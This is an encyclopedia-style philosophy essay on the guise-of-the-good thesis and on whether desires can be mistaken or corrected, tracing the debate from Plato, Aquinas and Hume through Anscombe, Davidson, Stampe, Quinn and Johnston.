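# The guise of the good and whether desires can be corrected

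## Why beliefs are said to answer to the world and desires are not

The guise of the good is the thesis that a person sees whatever she desires as in some way good. It goes back to Plato, and philosophers argue about it partly because it bears on whether desires can be mistaken. Everyone accepts that a belief can be wrong. It is much less clear whether a desire can be wrong, as opposed to unwise to act on or impossible to fulfil, and philosophers who follow David Hume think that ultimately it cannot.

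A woman believes that there is milk in the fridge, and she also wants there to be milk in the fridge. When she opens the door and finds none, she immediately stops believing it. If she kept insisting that there was milk while staring at the empty shelf, anyone watching would think something had gone wrong with her. The same discovery doesn't remove her desire. If anything, it makes the desire stronger, and she goes out to the shop.

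Beliefs should change to match the world, while desires move people to change the world to match them. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. The standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), in which a man goes shopping with a list and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If both papers say "coffee" but the basket holds tea, the detective has written something false, while the shopper's list contains no error. In Anscombe's words, quoted in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001), "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". Michael Thompson's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), adds that the detective would fix the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in his basket. Anscombe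 was discussing intentions and orders, but the point extends fairly easily to desires. An imperative such as "Shut the door" is not false when the door is open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares desires to imperatives and beliefs to declarative sentences.

### From the metaphor to a definition

Michael Smith, who defended Hume's side in a 1987 paper and again in *The Moral Problem* (1994), tried to replace the picture of lists and baskets with a claim about dispositions. Let p be any proposition, such as that there is milk in the fridge. A belief that p tends to cease to exist when the believer has a perception with the content that not p. A desire that p tends to endure through that same perception, and it disposes the person to bring it about that p. Smith thus describes how the two kinds of state behave in a mind, without using the word "should".

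Sobel and Copp think Smith's description is false of many minds. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what looks like a puddle ahead, but she has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, because she recognizes the mirage. Smith could require that the perceiver accept what she sees, but accepting it is believing it, so his definition of belief would be circular. They think the description also fails for some desires. Sue wants the 49ers to win but stops wanting it when they start losing. Her desire vanishes when on Smith's account it should endure, yet it was surely a desire while it lasted.

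One response is to return to a normative account. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that beliefs and desires differ in their normative relations. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes the resulting definition, on which a state is a desire that P if, whenever P is not the case, the state gives its owner "a subjective reason to make P the case". Sobel and Copp had already raised doubts about normative accounts in general. If the idea is that a belief ought to be true whereas a desire may properly go unsatisfied, the account must explain how truth differs from satisfaction, which is what direction of fit was meant to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little sign of a coming consensus.

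This dispute matters less than one might expect to the question of whether desires can be corrected, because all sides agree that the woman still wants milk when she finds none in the fridge. The definitions all concern this kind of case, in which a desire survives the absence of its object. None of them shows that a desire would, or should, survive every other fact, such as the fact (if it is one) that milk is not worth having. So a desire may have two standards of success, one for getting its object and one for being right about it. In the 1980s and 1990s, Dennis Stampe and Warren Quinn took up the puzzle of how a single state could have both.

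### Hume's stronger claim

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume maintains that a passion "contains not any representative quality". An idea can conflict with truth because it is a copy, and a copy can differ from its original. A passion copies nothing, so it cannot conflict with truth in this way. When he is angry, Hume writes, he no more refers to some further object than when he is thirsty, sick, or over five feet tall. He concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease.

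Taken literally, Hume's argument is hard to believe, because anger is usually at somebody and the woman's desire is for milk. Smith's definition also implies that desires are about something, since a desire that p has p as its content. Sobel and Copp treat direction of fit as the modern form of Hume's remark, though it is a weaker claim. On the modern version, a desire has a content but does not present it as true, so a false content is not a fault in the desire.

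The Humean theory of motivation rests on this contrast. It holds that belief alone never moves anyone to act, and that a separate desire, which does not answer to facts as beliefs do, is always needed. The woman may believe that the fridge is empty, that the shop is open and that she has money in her pocket, but she stays on the sofa unless she wants milk, or something that milk would help her get. Smith argues for the theory in three steps. First, to have a reason that moves one is to have a goal. Second, to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit. Third, only desires are states of that sort, so every such reason includes a desire. The argument depends mainly on the third step, which a philosopher would reject if they thought that some beliefs also set goals, or that desires were themselves a kind of belief.

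Neil Sinhababu defends a version that he describes as stronger than Smith's. It holds that action requires a desire and a belief about means, but no other mental state, and that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. Only the second claim bears on whether desires can be corrected, and it allows a good deal of correction.

### What Humeans let reason correct

A final desire is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is for a means to something else. A person can desire the same thing in both ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would otherwise lose sleep.

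Hume accepts that instrumental desires can be corrected. He says people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on the false supposition that something exists, or when the person chooses means that will not bring about the end. In either case the passion gives way as soon as the person sees the mistake. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once he is convinced that it isn't. If he wills an action as the way to a good he wants, he becomes indifferent to the action once he sees that it won't get him there. Even then, Hume insists, strictly speaking the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion.

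In the fruit example, discovering a fact ends the desire for a particular fruit, which is what Hume's opponents say can happen. But the desire for a delicious taste remains and can be directed at another fruit, so the example proves less than it may seem to. It fits Sinhababu's rule, since the reasoning that ended the desire for the fruit had the desire for a delicious taste among its premises. On the Humean view, any such chain of reasoning traces back to a desire that no discovery about the world can show to be mistaken.

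Some who accept Hume's account of motivation allow more than this. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) agrees that final desires are neither true nor false but still thinks they are open to criticism. A person may fail to want something he would want if he vividly imagined it, an idea Smith takes from Bernard Williams. Or his desires may lack the generality and unity that reflection would give them. These are real faults, but they concern how a person's desires fit with one another and with his feelings. A thoroughly unified set of final desires could pass every such check and still be directed at something worthless. Smith grants that people with coherent sets of desires may want very different things.

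### Why the guise of the good threatens the contrast

If whatever a person desires seems to her in some way good, then her desire involves a view of what the world is like. The woman at the fridge wants milk, and in wanting it she sees something good about having it. Learning that there is nothing good about having milk would count against her desire, although finding the shelf empty does not. This applies to final desires as much as to instrumental ones.

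A Humean can answer by repeating Hume's remark about judgments. People may tend to think well of what they want, but if that thought is false, the mistake is in the thought and not in the desire that accompanies it. This answer relies on a distinction that Lauria and Deonna (2017) draw in the introduction to their collection *The Nature of Desire*. The fact that desiring involves a positive evaluation does not imply that desiring *is* a positive evaluation. To challenge Hume, a defender of the guise of the good has to hold that the desire is itself an evaluation. The two main ways of doing so are the appearance view, on which a desire is a perception-like seeming that its object is good, and desire-as-belief, on which a desire is a belief that its object is good or that there is reason to pursue it.

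### Four things "desires can be corrected" might mean

Suppose the evaluation does belong to the desire itself. It is tempting to conclude that desires can be corrected and leave it there, but the phrase covers at least four claims:

1. A desire can be inaccurate. Its object may fail to be good in the way it seems to be, whether or not the person ever gets it.
2. Reasoning can change a desire by showing it to be inaccurate.
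3. Experience can change a desire by showing it to be inaccurate.
4. Different agents, once corrected, would end up with the same desires.

The words "by showing it to be inaccurate" matter in the two middle claims because a desire can change without being shown to be inaccurate. Sue's enthusiasm for the 49ers changes with experience about as readily as any desire could, but a run of defeats is no evidence that their winning was never worth wanting. A blow to the head can also change what somebody wants. A desire is responsive, in the sense that matters for correction, if it tends to change when reasoning or experience shows it to be inaccurate.

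Reasoning does not always correct an inaccurate mental state. A straight stick half under water still looks bent to someone who has measured it and knows the optics. A desire might persist in the same way. Suppose a man wants his dead rival's reputation to sink, for no further purpose. He thinks it over and concludes that there would be nothing good in it, but he wants it as much as before.

Even if reasoning can change a desire, experience may not be able to. A proof can correct some false beliefs about prime numbers that no amount of observation could. Similarly, a woman might want her name to stay on the town hall for two centuries after her death. An argument might persuade her that this is worth nothing, and her desire might fade as a result. But she won't be alive to find the outcome disappointing, so experience could teach her about its worth only through something similar.

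Even people whose desires respond to experience may not agree. Suppose two sisters want fame, get some, and find it hollow. One ends up wanting above all to keep a garden, the other to teach. Each has lost an inaccurate desire and may have acquired an accurate one. If there are more good things than one life has room for, correction could leave people disagreeing as much as before. People could also come to agree without being corrected, for example if a drug gave everyone the same desires.

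Each version of the guise of the good therefore faces four separate tests, of accuracy, reasoning, experience and convergence, and passing one is no evidence of passing another. Convergence matters most for the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be.

### What would make a desire mistaken

All four tests presuppose some standard that a desire can fail to meet, and the most direct way to supply one is realism about value, the view that some things are good independently of what anyone wants or believes. A realist about kindness thinks that it would still be good even if everyone came to despise it. G. E. Moore held a strong form of the view, on which goodness is not a natural property at all. Smith, who groups Plato with Moore, objects that such a theory cannot explain why two situations alike in every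 natural respect must also be equally desirable. The objection is serious, but it applies specifically to non-natural goodness, and a realist could hold that goodness is a natural property that does not depend on anyone's wants.

A desire can be mistaken in the full sense only if its object's goodness, or lack of it, is due to something other than that desire. Suppose milk is good simply because a woman wants it. Her desire both presents the milk as good and makes it good, so it cannot be mistaken, just as a king whose every word is law cannot misstate the law.

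Views other than realism could also supply a standard for desires to answer to. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith proposed that the desirable is whatever everyone would want for its own sake if their desires and beliefs were immune to reasoned criticism. A person's present desire can then fall short of the standard, because it does not set that standard. But the standard still consists of desires, and it exists only if those ideal agents would in fact agree. Smith now thinks his 1994 argument for that conclusion does not work, and argues instead from what it is to be an agent.

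The guise of the good does not by itself settle whether desires can be corrected. Lauria and Deonna, describing Graham Oddie's view that desires are appearances of value, note that a thing can seem valuable without being so, as a road can look wet when it is dry. So someone could accept that to want a thing is for it to seem good, and still think that nothing is good. If they were right, every desire would be inaccurate, and the only way to correct one would be to stop having it.

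## The doctrine that all wanting aims at the good, from Plato to Davidson

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates tells Polus, an admirer of rhetoric, that a tyrant can kill, banish and rob whomever he likes and still not do what he wants. People take medicine to get well, Socrates says, and make dangerous sea voyages to get rich. In the same way, they walk or stand still because they think it better to do so, and a tyrant puts a man to death because he thinks it better for himself. Socrates says that people wish for the good they hope to get from an act, not for the act itself, and that nobody wishes for what is bad. So if the killing is really worse for the tyrant, he has done what he "thinks fit", in W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation, but not what he wishes. Polus agrees to each step, then suggests that Socrates would envy such a man anyway.

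### Plato's two claims

Rachel Barney, in *Plato on the Desire for the Good* (2010), distinguishes two claims that are conflated in this argument. The Appearance thesis is that people desire only what they take to be good. The Reality thesis is that they desire only what is in fact good. Polus's favourite example of a flourishing criminal is Archelaus, the tyrant of Macedonia. Suppose that Archelaus seeks power, and that power without wisdom does him no good. On the Appearance thesis, he does want power, but he is wrong to think it good for him. On the Reality thesis, he is mistaken about what he wants, which is not power but some good that he expected to find in it.

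If only the Appearance thesis is true, Archelaus can list his desires accurately but needs to learn that some of the things he wants are worthless. The Reality thesis allows a deeper error, since he may be wrong about what he wants, and someone else may know better. Barney takes a simple case from Gerasimos Santas, in which a diner who wants pepper reaches for the salt. A friend who sees the mistake can tell him that he doesn't really want the salt, and Socrates thinks he can tell a tyrant the same about the things he pursues.

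Plato argues for the Appearance thesis in the *Meno*. Meno has defined virtue as desiring fine things and being able to get them, and Socrates replies that everybody desires good things, so that desire distinguishes nobody. Some people pursue bad things, but they think those things will benefit them. The only real exception would be someone who wanted something she knew would harm her. She would also know that harm makes people miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. The last step looks weak, since a smoker can want the cigarette without wanting the cough. Barney thinks Plato doesn't need that step, because he has to show only that people want things after finding them valuable in some way, not that they weigh every desire against their long-term happiness.

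The Reality thesis is harder to defend. Something moved Archelaus to kill people, and if it wasn't a desire, Plato has to explain what other state could do everything a desire does. Barney also finds an ambiguity in the claim that Archelaus wants to kill his enemies if it is better for him. It can mean that he will form the desire if he thinks the killing beneficial, or that whether he has the desire now depends on whether the killing really is beneficial. Polus accepts the claim in one sense and Socrates uses it in the other. Barney's solution is to read the Reality thesis as a clarification of the Appearance thesis, on which people who want something are trying to get what is really good and can fail.

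Chafets (2021), in *The Good and Its Guises*, keeps more of what Socrates says. On his reading, every desire people act on includes a condition. Archelaus wants his enemies dead provided that this is good. If he has them killed and it isn't good, he hasn't done what he wanted, even if he never finds out. Similarly, a woman who wants the mushrooms in the wood for supper, provided that they are safe, doesn't get what she wanted if she picks poisonous ones.

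Both readings allow a final desire to be mistaken, and both imply that the person who has it would be glad to learn of the mistake. Plato says something close to this in the *Republic*. Many people would settle for seeming just, but with the good "nobody is content with the possession of the appearance". Even if everyone wants the real good, correcting people's desires may not bring those desires together. The good in the *Gorgias* is what is better for the person who acts, so two men who each want what is best for himself may compete for the same throne. Plato needs a separate argument, that injustice is the worst condition a soul can be in, to show that neither should want to seize it.

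### Aquinas and the apparent good

In the thirteenth century, Aquinas gave the Appearance thesis its classic wording in *Summa Theologiae*: "whatever man desires, he desires it under the aspect of good". In the same work's question on *The Objects of the Will*, he argues that an appetite is an inclination, and that a thing inclines only toward what resembles and suits it. He adds that whatever exists is good insofar as it exists, and concludes that every inclination is toward some good.

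Aquinas explains how someone can want something bad by distinguishing appetites by what they follow. A natural appetite, such as a plant's tendency to grow, follows a form that exists in nature, and it tends toward a real good. The appetite of an animal or a person follows a form that the creature has apprehended, so the creature only has to apprehend the object as good, whether or not it is. Desires can therefore be inaccurate, because apprehension can go wrong. Aquinas also considers the objection that the will should be able to take in both good and bad, just as sight takes in both black and white. He answers that the will does take in both, but that it relates to the bad by avoiding it.

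Someone who doubts that everything is good insofar as it exists will not accept this argument. More recent defenders start from intentional action instead. According to *Guise of the Good* (Tenenbaum 2013), virtually all the arguments for the thesis begin from the role that the good seems to play in such action.

### Good because wanted

Thomas Hobbes agreed with Plato that people desire what they think good, but he reversed the explanation. He wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that whatever a man desires is what he calls good, "there being nothing simply and absolutely so". As Barney points out, Plato held that people want things because they believe them good, whereas Hobbes held that they call things good because they want them. In *The modern guise of the good*, Orsi introduces Thomas Pink's explanation of this change. The scholastic philosopher Francisco Suárez had held that goodness moves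 people as a purpose does. Hobbes rejected causes of that kind, so for him the desire itself causes the action, and the word "good" merely indicates that getting the object would satisfy the desire.

Spinoza wrote in the *Ethics* that people judge a thing good because they desire it, rather than desiring it because they judge it good. Nietzsche also thought desire came first. In *The Tablet of Our Overcomings*, Sandis (2021) connects Nietzsche's view with the confusion of cause and effect that Nietzsche attacks in *Twilight of the Idols*. On this account, people find things valuable in proportion to how hard they strive for them, and then suppose that they were striving because the things were valuable.

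The formula remains true on all these views, since people still see whatever they want as good. But it no longer gives anyone a way to correct a final desire. Suppose a man wants above all to inspire fear. For Hobbes, inspiring fear is good for this man because he wants it, so his desire cannot be mistaken. The claim that desires cause judgements of goodness is weaker, because a judgement caused by a desire may still be false. If inspiring fear is in fact worthless, someone could convince the man of this, and he would give up his judgement. But he would have no reason to give up his desire, because it never depended on that judgement.

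Spinoza may agree with Hobbes less than he seems to. Orsi describes Matthew Kisner's reading, on which a desire for a cake involves an idea of the cake as, for example, delicious, and this idea, not the mere wanting, justifies judging the cake good. Finding out that the cake tastes of soap would then count against the desire. But Hume allowed the same correction in the case of the fruit, and it leaves the desire for delicious things unchanged.

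Other philosophers kept the old order of explanation but weakened the doctrine. John Locke first held that people always pursue the greatest apparent good. He later decided that present uneasiness moves them, and that they can prefer less than the greatest good they acknowledge. Kant called the thesis "the old formula of the Schools" and restricted it to what people will under the direction of reason. According to Orsi, it fell into relative obscurity after Kant until 1957.

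### Anscombe's question and the saucer of mud

Anscombe revived the thesis in *Intention* by arguing that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the person's reason. In one of Tenenbaum's examples, a man has shot the sheriff. "Because I wanted to avoid arrest" answers the question in this sense, but an explanation of how pressure on the trigger releases the bullet does not.

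Such an answer usually invites another "Why?", this time about the thing the man wanted. For Anscombe, the questions end when he gives a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what is desirable about the thing. Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, uses needs as an example. Once we know that a thing would meet a basic need that a person recognizes in himself, we understand why he wants it and have nothing left to ask.

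Anscombe then imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. He adds that philosophers have taught that anything can be an object of desire. Anscombe calls this "fair nonsense". Nobody can make sense of his wanting the mud until he says what he sees as good about it.

She then compares wanting with judging. Truth is the object of judgement and good is the object of wanting, but it doesn't follow that everything people judge is true or that everything they want is good. This comparison supplies a standard that the shopping list seemed to lack. If the shopper has written down something that is not worth buying, the fault lies in the list, even if he buys exactly what it says. The comparison has shaped the debate, though scholars dispute whether Anscombe held the guise of the good in its usual form,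 as Orsi's survey article *The Guise of the Good* notes.

The famous example of the saucer of mud is flawed. Tenenbaum, who defends the thesis, objects that a saucer of mud is not a proper object of desire, because it is neither an action nor a state of affairs. Strictly speaking, one can't want a saucer of mud any more than one can believe a saucer of mud. Platts similarly asks whether the man wants someone to give him the saucer, to own it, or to have it at his disposal. Our puzzlement may come from not knowing what he wants rather than from his failure to see any good in it.

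We can easily repair the example by supposing that the man wants to keep a saucer of mud on his desk, or by using Joseph Raz's case of someone who wants to count blades of grass. These desires have clear objects but still seem baffling. Yet Tenenbaum concedes that an opponent can insist they are unusual but perfectly coherent. The opponent has a point, since our failure to understand a desire is only weak evidence that nobody could have it.

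Platts describes an outsider who lives among people with strange customs until he finds himself moved to join in one of their rituals, such as gnawing the bones of the dead. He sees the ritual as somehow desirable, but he can't yet say what is desirable about it. If Platts is right that this can happen, a person can see something as good without being able to give the characterisation that Anscombe asks for.

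A critic might also worry that the thesis excludes nothing. When Milton's Satan takes evil as his good, Anscombe asks what the good of it is, and readily finds an answer in the liberty of a will that refuses to submit. If an answer is always so easy to find, "good" may mean no more than "wanted". Barney replies on Plato's behalf that the thesis is about what wanting is, an attempt to get something right, and was never supposed to limit what people can want. Hobbes denied that wanting is such an attempt.

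### Judging better and wanting more

Donald Davidson took up Aquinas's formula in a 1970 essay on weakness of will. Platts quotes his remark that there is "an air of self-evidence" about the idea that whoever acts intentionally acts in the light of some imagined good. In the same essay, Davidson states the principle that if a person judges it would be better to do x than y, she wants to do x more than she wants to do y.

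Tenenbaum points out that Davidson's principle runs in the opposite direction from the guise of the good, on which whoever wants a thing sees some good in it. Davidson's principle is that whoever judges one thing better than another wants it more. This rules out a woman who judges a quiet life better than fame and still wants fame more. But it allows her to want fame more if she thinks the two equally good or has no view on the matter, and it doesn't require her to see anything good in fame.

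If wanting something involves seeing it as good, then a desire can be inaccurate, but it might persist after the person has learned better. According to Davidson's principle, a person who judges one thing better than another also wants it more. A woman who concluded by reasoning that a quiet life is better than fame would therefore come to want the quiet life more than fame.

The principle is also much easier to doubt. Davidson said it seems obvious that we can think one thing better and want another more. He claimed only that the principle is true on some natural reading, and he explained weakness of will by distinguishing two kinds of evaluative judgement. Barney gives the example of a guest who, by the fifteenth course of a banquet, still believes that the fish is excellent but has no desire for it. A defender could answer that the guest no longer thinks it would be good to eat any.

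Tenenbaum thinks the best argument for the principle is that a judgement of what is better can be enough to explain a choice. He thinks this argument supports at most the weaker claim that, in normal cases, someone who judges an action good overall has at least some desire to do it. If only this weaker claim is true, reasoning can give a person a new desire without weakening the one she already had.

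The guise of the good is distinct from motivational internalism, the view that whoever judges an action morally right is moved to do it. The good that a desire aims at need not be moral good. A jewel thief may judge that stealing is wrong and feel no pull toward honesty. If such a thief is possible, internalism is false, but he still wants the jewels for their beauty or their price and so sees something good in having them. Tenenbaum concludes that even the strongest version of the guise of the good neither implies internalism nor follows from it.

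### What "seeing as good" might be

Aquinas wrote of apprehending a thing as good, Davidson of judging it better, and Anscombe of what a person could say if asked. They left it unclear what state a person is in when she sees something as good, and how that state is related to her desire. Barney argues that, for Plato, the belief that a thing is good and the desire for it are two states, and the belief causes the desire. One of her reasons is that Plato thinks people can desire only what they lack, although they can still believe a thing is good once they have it. If she is right, Plato's view is not a direct ancestor of the theories on which a desire is itself a belief or a perception of value. A Humean could then accept Plato's account and insist that any error lies in the belief, and that the desire is merely its effect.

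Suppose instead that the desire and the evaluation are a single state. If that state is a belief, the smoker in Orsi's survey is a problem. She judges that smoking is entirely bad, including the pleasure it gives her, and lights a cigarette anyway, so she would have to believe what she sincerely denies. If the state is an appearance, she is no more puzzling than someone who knows that a stick is straight and still sees it as bent, but then her desire may be just as hard to remove by argument. Infants are a problem for both proposals, because a baby who reaches for a rattle seems to want it but presumably lacks the concept of good she would need to judge it good or see it as good.

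## Stampe and Quinn, 1986 to 1993: desire as a way of seeming good

In *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, Gregory asks why desires make actions rational, using the example of Evita, who prefers adventure to beer and beer to caffeine. She can climb in the Alps, tour a brewery or sit in a café, and nothing else she wants bears on the choice. It is obviously rational for her to climb. Her desire disposes her to climb, but she may also be disposed to squint in bright light, and nobody would call her irrational for failing to squint. She may even be disposed to trust her own opinions too much, and acting on that disposition makes her less rational. If a desire is just another disposition, it is hard to see why it should affect what it is rational for her to do.

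Dennis Stampe and Warren Quinn both argued that wanting something makes it rational to pursue it because the person who wants it sees it as good.

### The man who turns on radios

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Quinn imagines being in a strange state that makes him turn on a radio whenever he sees one that is off. He isn't trying to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that this behaviour is no mere reflex, because the state works together with his beliefs to produce action, as a desire does. He will enter a room because he believes there is a radio inside, but not if he believes it is wired to a bomb. Yet Quinn thinks the state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, even when he would lose nothing by doing so. It may help to cause the act, but "it does not make the act sensible".

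Quinn gave no argument for this verdict, so Smithies and Weiss supply one. They hold that a person has a reason, in the sense that matters for rationality, only if reflection would make it rational for her to believe that she has it. When the radio man reflects, he finds that he doesn't feel like listening, doesn't enjoy working the switch, and expects no benefit for himself or anyone else. He can discover his disposition only by watching what he does, and the mere fact that someone tends to do a thing doesn't count in favour of doing it.

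The case is a problem for purely motivational accounts, on which wanting something is just being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On these accounts, the man wants to turn on radios. A defender could accept this and say that some desires give no reason to act, but then the disposition can't be what makes it rational for Evita to climb. The defender could instead deny that the man wants to turn on radios, as Smithies and Weiss do, but that would mean giving up the account.

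Neither conclusion shows that the radio man is missing an appearance of value. Smithies and Weiss think he lacks feelings of attraction, and they leave open whether such feelings represent anything as good. According to Archer's *Do Desires Provide Reasons?*, Ruth Chang holds that feeling like wearing pink is itself a reason to wear pink, even if there is nothing else to say for it. Humeans can appeal to feelings too. Baker (2014) points out in *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire* that Hume thought having a desire feels like something, and that Sinhababu agrees. Such a Humean can say that the radio man has no desire because the thought of a playing radio gives him no pleasure. She would still have to explain why pleasure makes it rational to act, but the prospect of enjoying something is a more promising place to start than the fact that one keeps doing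 it.

In his dissertation, *The Rational Significance of Desire* (2013), Archer concludes that there is good reason to think a desire has no more rational significance than a coin toss. Suppose a woman believes it is raining because she sees rain, and she has no other evidence about the weather. If she had tossed a coin instead of looking, she could not rationally have believed it was raining. But if she orders soup because she wants soup, she could have let a coin pick the soup, and the choice would have been just as permissible. Archer thinks his argument works even if desires represent their objects as good.

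The comparison between desires and coin tosses seems to fail because ignoring a desire can be irrational. Evita does nothing irrational if she tosses a coin and disregards the result, but she apparently does act irrationally if she spends the day in a café when she would much rather be on a mountain.

### Stampe's account

Stampe had already attacked motivational accounts of desire in *Defining Desire* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, which means missing both serves and losing the point. The belief makes him so nervous that he becomes disposed to serve that way. He is then disposed to do what he believes will make him double-fault, even though he doesn't want to double-fault.

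Some philosophers respond that a desire must have the function of producing the action, and that worrying about a double fault does not have the function of causing one. This answers the case of the tennis player but not that of the radio man. Even if someone had built the disposition into him so that radios would get turned on, he would have no more reason to turn them on than before.

Stampe's own view, in *The Authority of Desire* (1987), is that to want something is for it to seem good, much as a wall may look red. Goodness is not a simple quality like colour, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares desire to seeing a man as looking like Mikhail Gorbachev. Seeing him that way takes more than registering light and colour, but it isn't the same as believing that he is Gorbachev, since someone can have the experience while knowing that the man is an actor.

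Stampe separates seeming good from being believed good by asking what a person can consistently claim. A woman can consistently say she believes a swim in the cold sea would be good, although it doesn't seem good to her and she doesn't want it. But according to Stampe, she can't consistently say she wants the swim although it doesn't seem good to her. A Humean won't accept this second claim, because Humeans think people can want things that don't seem good to them in any way.

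The "authority" in Stampe's title comes from the comparison with perception. If a wall looks red, it is normally rational to believe that it is red. In the same way, Stampe thinks, if climbing seems good to Evita, it is normally rational for her to climb. Turning on radios doesn't seem good to the radio man, so he has no reason of this kind to do it. Gregory objects that appearances make beliefs rational, not actions.

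The comparison may also help with the baby who reaches for a rattle. She can see green without having the concept of green, so perhaps the rattle can seem good to her without her having the concept of good. Baker replies that a creature represents something as good only if it treats some aims as worth pursuing and others as not, which takes more sophistication than reaching for things and avoiding them. Archer suggests restricting the theory to desires that give reasons, since nobody thinks babies act on reasons. That would keep the explanation of Evita's choice but give up the claim that every desire is an appearance of the good.

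### The Müller-Lyer illusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in short fins. The fins fold back like arrowheads on one line and spread outward on the other. The line with the outward fins looks longer, and it still looks longer after someone measures both lines and stops believing that they differ.

On the appearance view, many desires persist in a similar way. A cigarette can still seem good to a smoker who judges that smoking is entirely bad.

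Conflicting desires also fit this model. Archer imagines someone at a party who has resolved to eat less cake. He wants a slice and also wants to refuse one. It would be irrational for him to believe both that he will eat the cake and that he won't, but having both desires is not irrational. Perceptions can conflict in the same way, as when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight.

These cases count against treating desires as beliefs, but not against Hume. If a desire represents nothing as good, it is no surprise that it outlasts the judgement that its object is worthless. Baker thinks introspection doesn't settle the matter either. When he attends to a craving for cake, he finds a nagging feeling, but nothing that represents cake as good and nothing that feels like a disposition to act. People will interpret the feeling according to the theory they already hold.

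The comparison with the Müller-Lyer illusion is more plausible for some desires than for others. If it held for all of them, no argument could remove a desire. Jennifer Hawkins reserves the word "desire" for states that people simply find themselves in. A wish to catch the 8:15 train usually isn't like that, because the traveller has worked out that she needs to catch it.

### Satisfied and accurate

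If a desire is an appearance of the good, it can succeed or fail in two ways. A desire that p is satisfied if p comes about, and it is accurate if p is good in the way it seems. Suppose Daniel, a retired teacher, wants to live in the village where he grew up, and wants this for its own sake.

He may move there and find that living there is as good as it seemed, in which case his desire is both satisfied and accurate. Or he may move there although there is nothing good about his living there. His desire is then satisfied, but it was inaccurate all along. If he never moves, but living there would have been good, his desire is accurate but unsatisfied, and he has been unlucky rather than mistaken. Finally, he may never move, when living there would have done nothing for him or anyone else. His desire is then both unsatisfied and inaccurate, though he may spend years regretting that he didn't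 move.

This distinction weakens the argument from direction of fit. As Archer points out, the difference in direction of fit separates wanting wine with dinner from believing that one is having it, which defenders of the appearance view never denied. They compare wanting wine with the appearance that having wine would be good, and both are at fault in the same case, when having wine would not be good.

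Smith's definition, on which a desire that p endures through a perception that not p, doesn't exclude the appearance view either. As Archer notes, appearances also endure through contrary perceptions. The stick, for example, still looks bent even when we perceive that it is straight.

The appearance view therefore adds a second standard to direction of fit and keeps the original contrast. Hume needed the stronger conclusion that a desire cannot be mistaken about anything. Archer prefers another reading of direction of fit, based on the fact that people call beliefs true or false but don't ordinarily say this of desires. He argues that this reading does rule out the appearance view. Ordinary speech seems weak evidence here, since people rarely call the look of a stick false even though it can be inaccurate.

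A better reply for the Humean, which Baker points out, is to treat desires like orders. An order to close a door can be bad, perhaps because someone is about to carry a sofa through it, without describing anything incorrectly. Similarly, the Humean can agree that Daniel's desire is open to criticism if living in the village would not be good, but deny that the desire represents living there as good. Goodness is then a standard for judging desires, but a desire that falls short of it is not inaccurate.

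Karl Schafer, whose argument Baker discusses, thinks that commands are closer to claims about value than this reply allows. Suppose someone tells you to close the door, you ask whether you should, and she says no. Her answer is baffling, which suggests that giving an order involves presenting the action as one that ought to be done. Baker gives a different explanation that also fits the example. People give orders to get things done, and by saying no the speaker has made it less likely that you will close the door.

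Direction of fit allows desires to have both standards, but that doesn't show that they do. To support the claim that a desire is an appearance of the good, Stampe and Quinn still depend on the argument that nothing else explains why it is rational to act on a desire.

### Johnston on feeling and value

Mark Johnston, whom McCormack (2023) groups with Stampe as a defender of the perceptual view, developed that argument by considering what it is like to act on a desire. In *The Authority of Affect* (2001), he replaces Quinn's radios with doorknobs. He imagines having a strong urge to turn them counterclockwise, with no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel. He would find his own behaviour unintelligible, and he thinks this is because nothing about turning the knobs appeals to him.

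By "affect" Johnston means feelings such as being charmed, drawn or repelled, and he holds that they can disclose value in roughly the way that hearing discloses sound. He compares the urge to turn knobs with sudden clairvoyance, in which a man finds himself convinced of exactly what is going on in the next room although he has seen and heard nothing. His convictions might all be true, but he would wonder why he had them until they had proved reliable. Someone who hears the neighbours through the wall doesn't need to wonder why he has his beliefs about them. Johnston thinks that, similarly, a person who feels the appeal of something doesn't normally need to ask why she wants it.

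He considers several simpler explanations of what the knob-turner lacks. Judging that turning knobs is worthwhile doesn't seem to be enough, since Johnston imagines forcing down a protein bar because he thinks he should put on weight, while still wondering why he is eating it. Adding discomfort to the urge and pleasure to its relief doesn't seem to help either, since he imagines a compulsion to wash one's hands as having both. Nor does the man need to approve of his own desire. A chess addict may wish he didn't want to play, yet he understands perfectly well why he does, because the game appeals to him.

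Appeal can also disappear while the judgement remains. In another of Johnston's examples, a lecturer teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time begins to hear his own words as if overhearing them in a bus station. He still believes that the course is valuable, and the students are enjoying it, but teaching it no longer seems good to him and he has to force himself to continue. This is the reverse of the Müller-Lyer cases, in which something still seems good to a person who no longer believes that it is.

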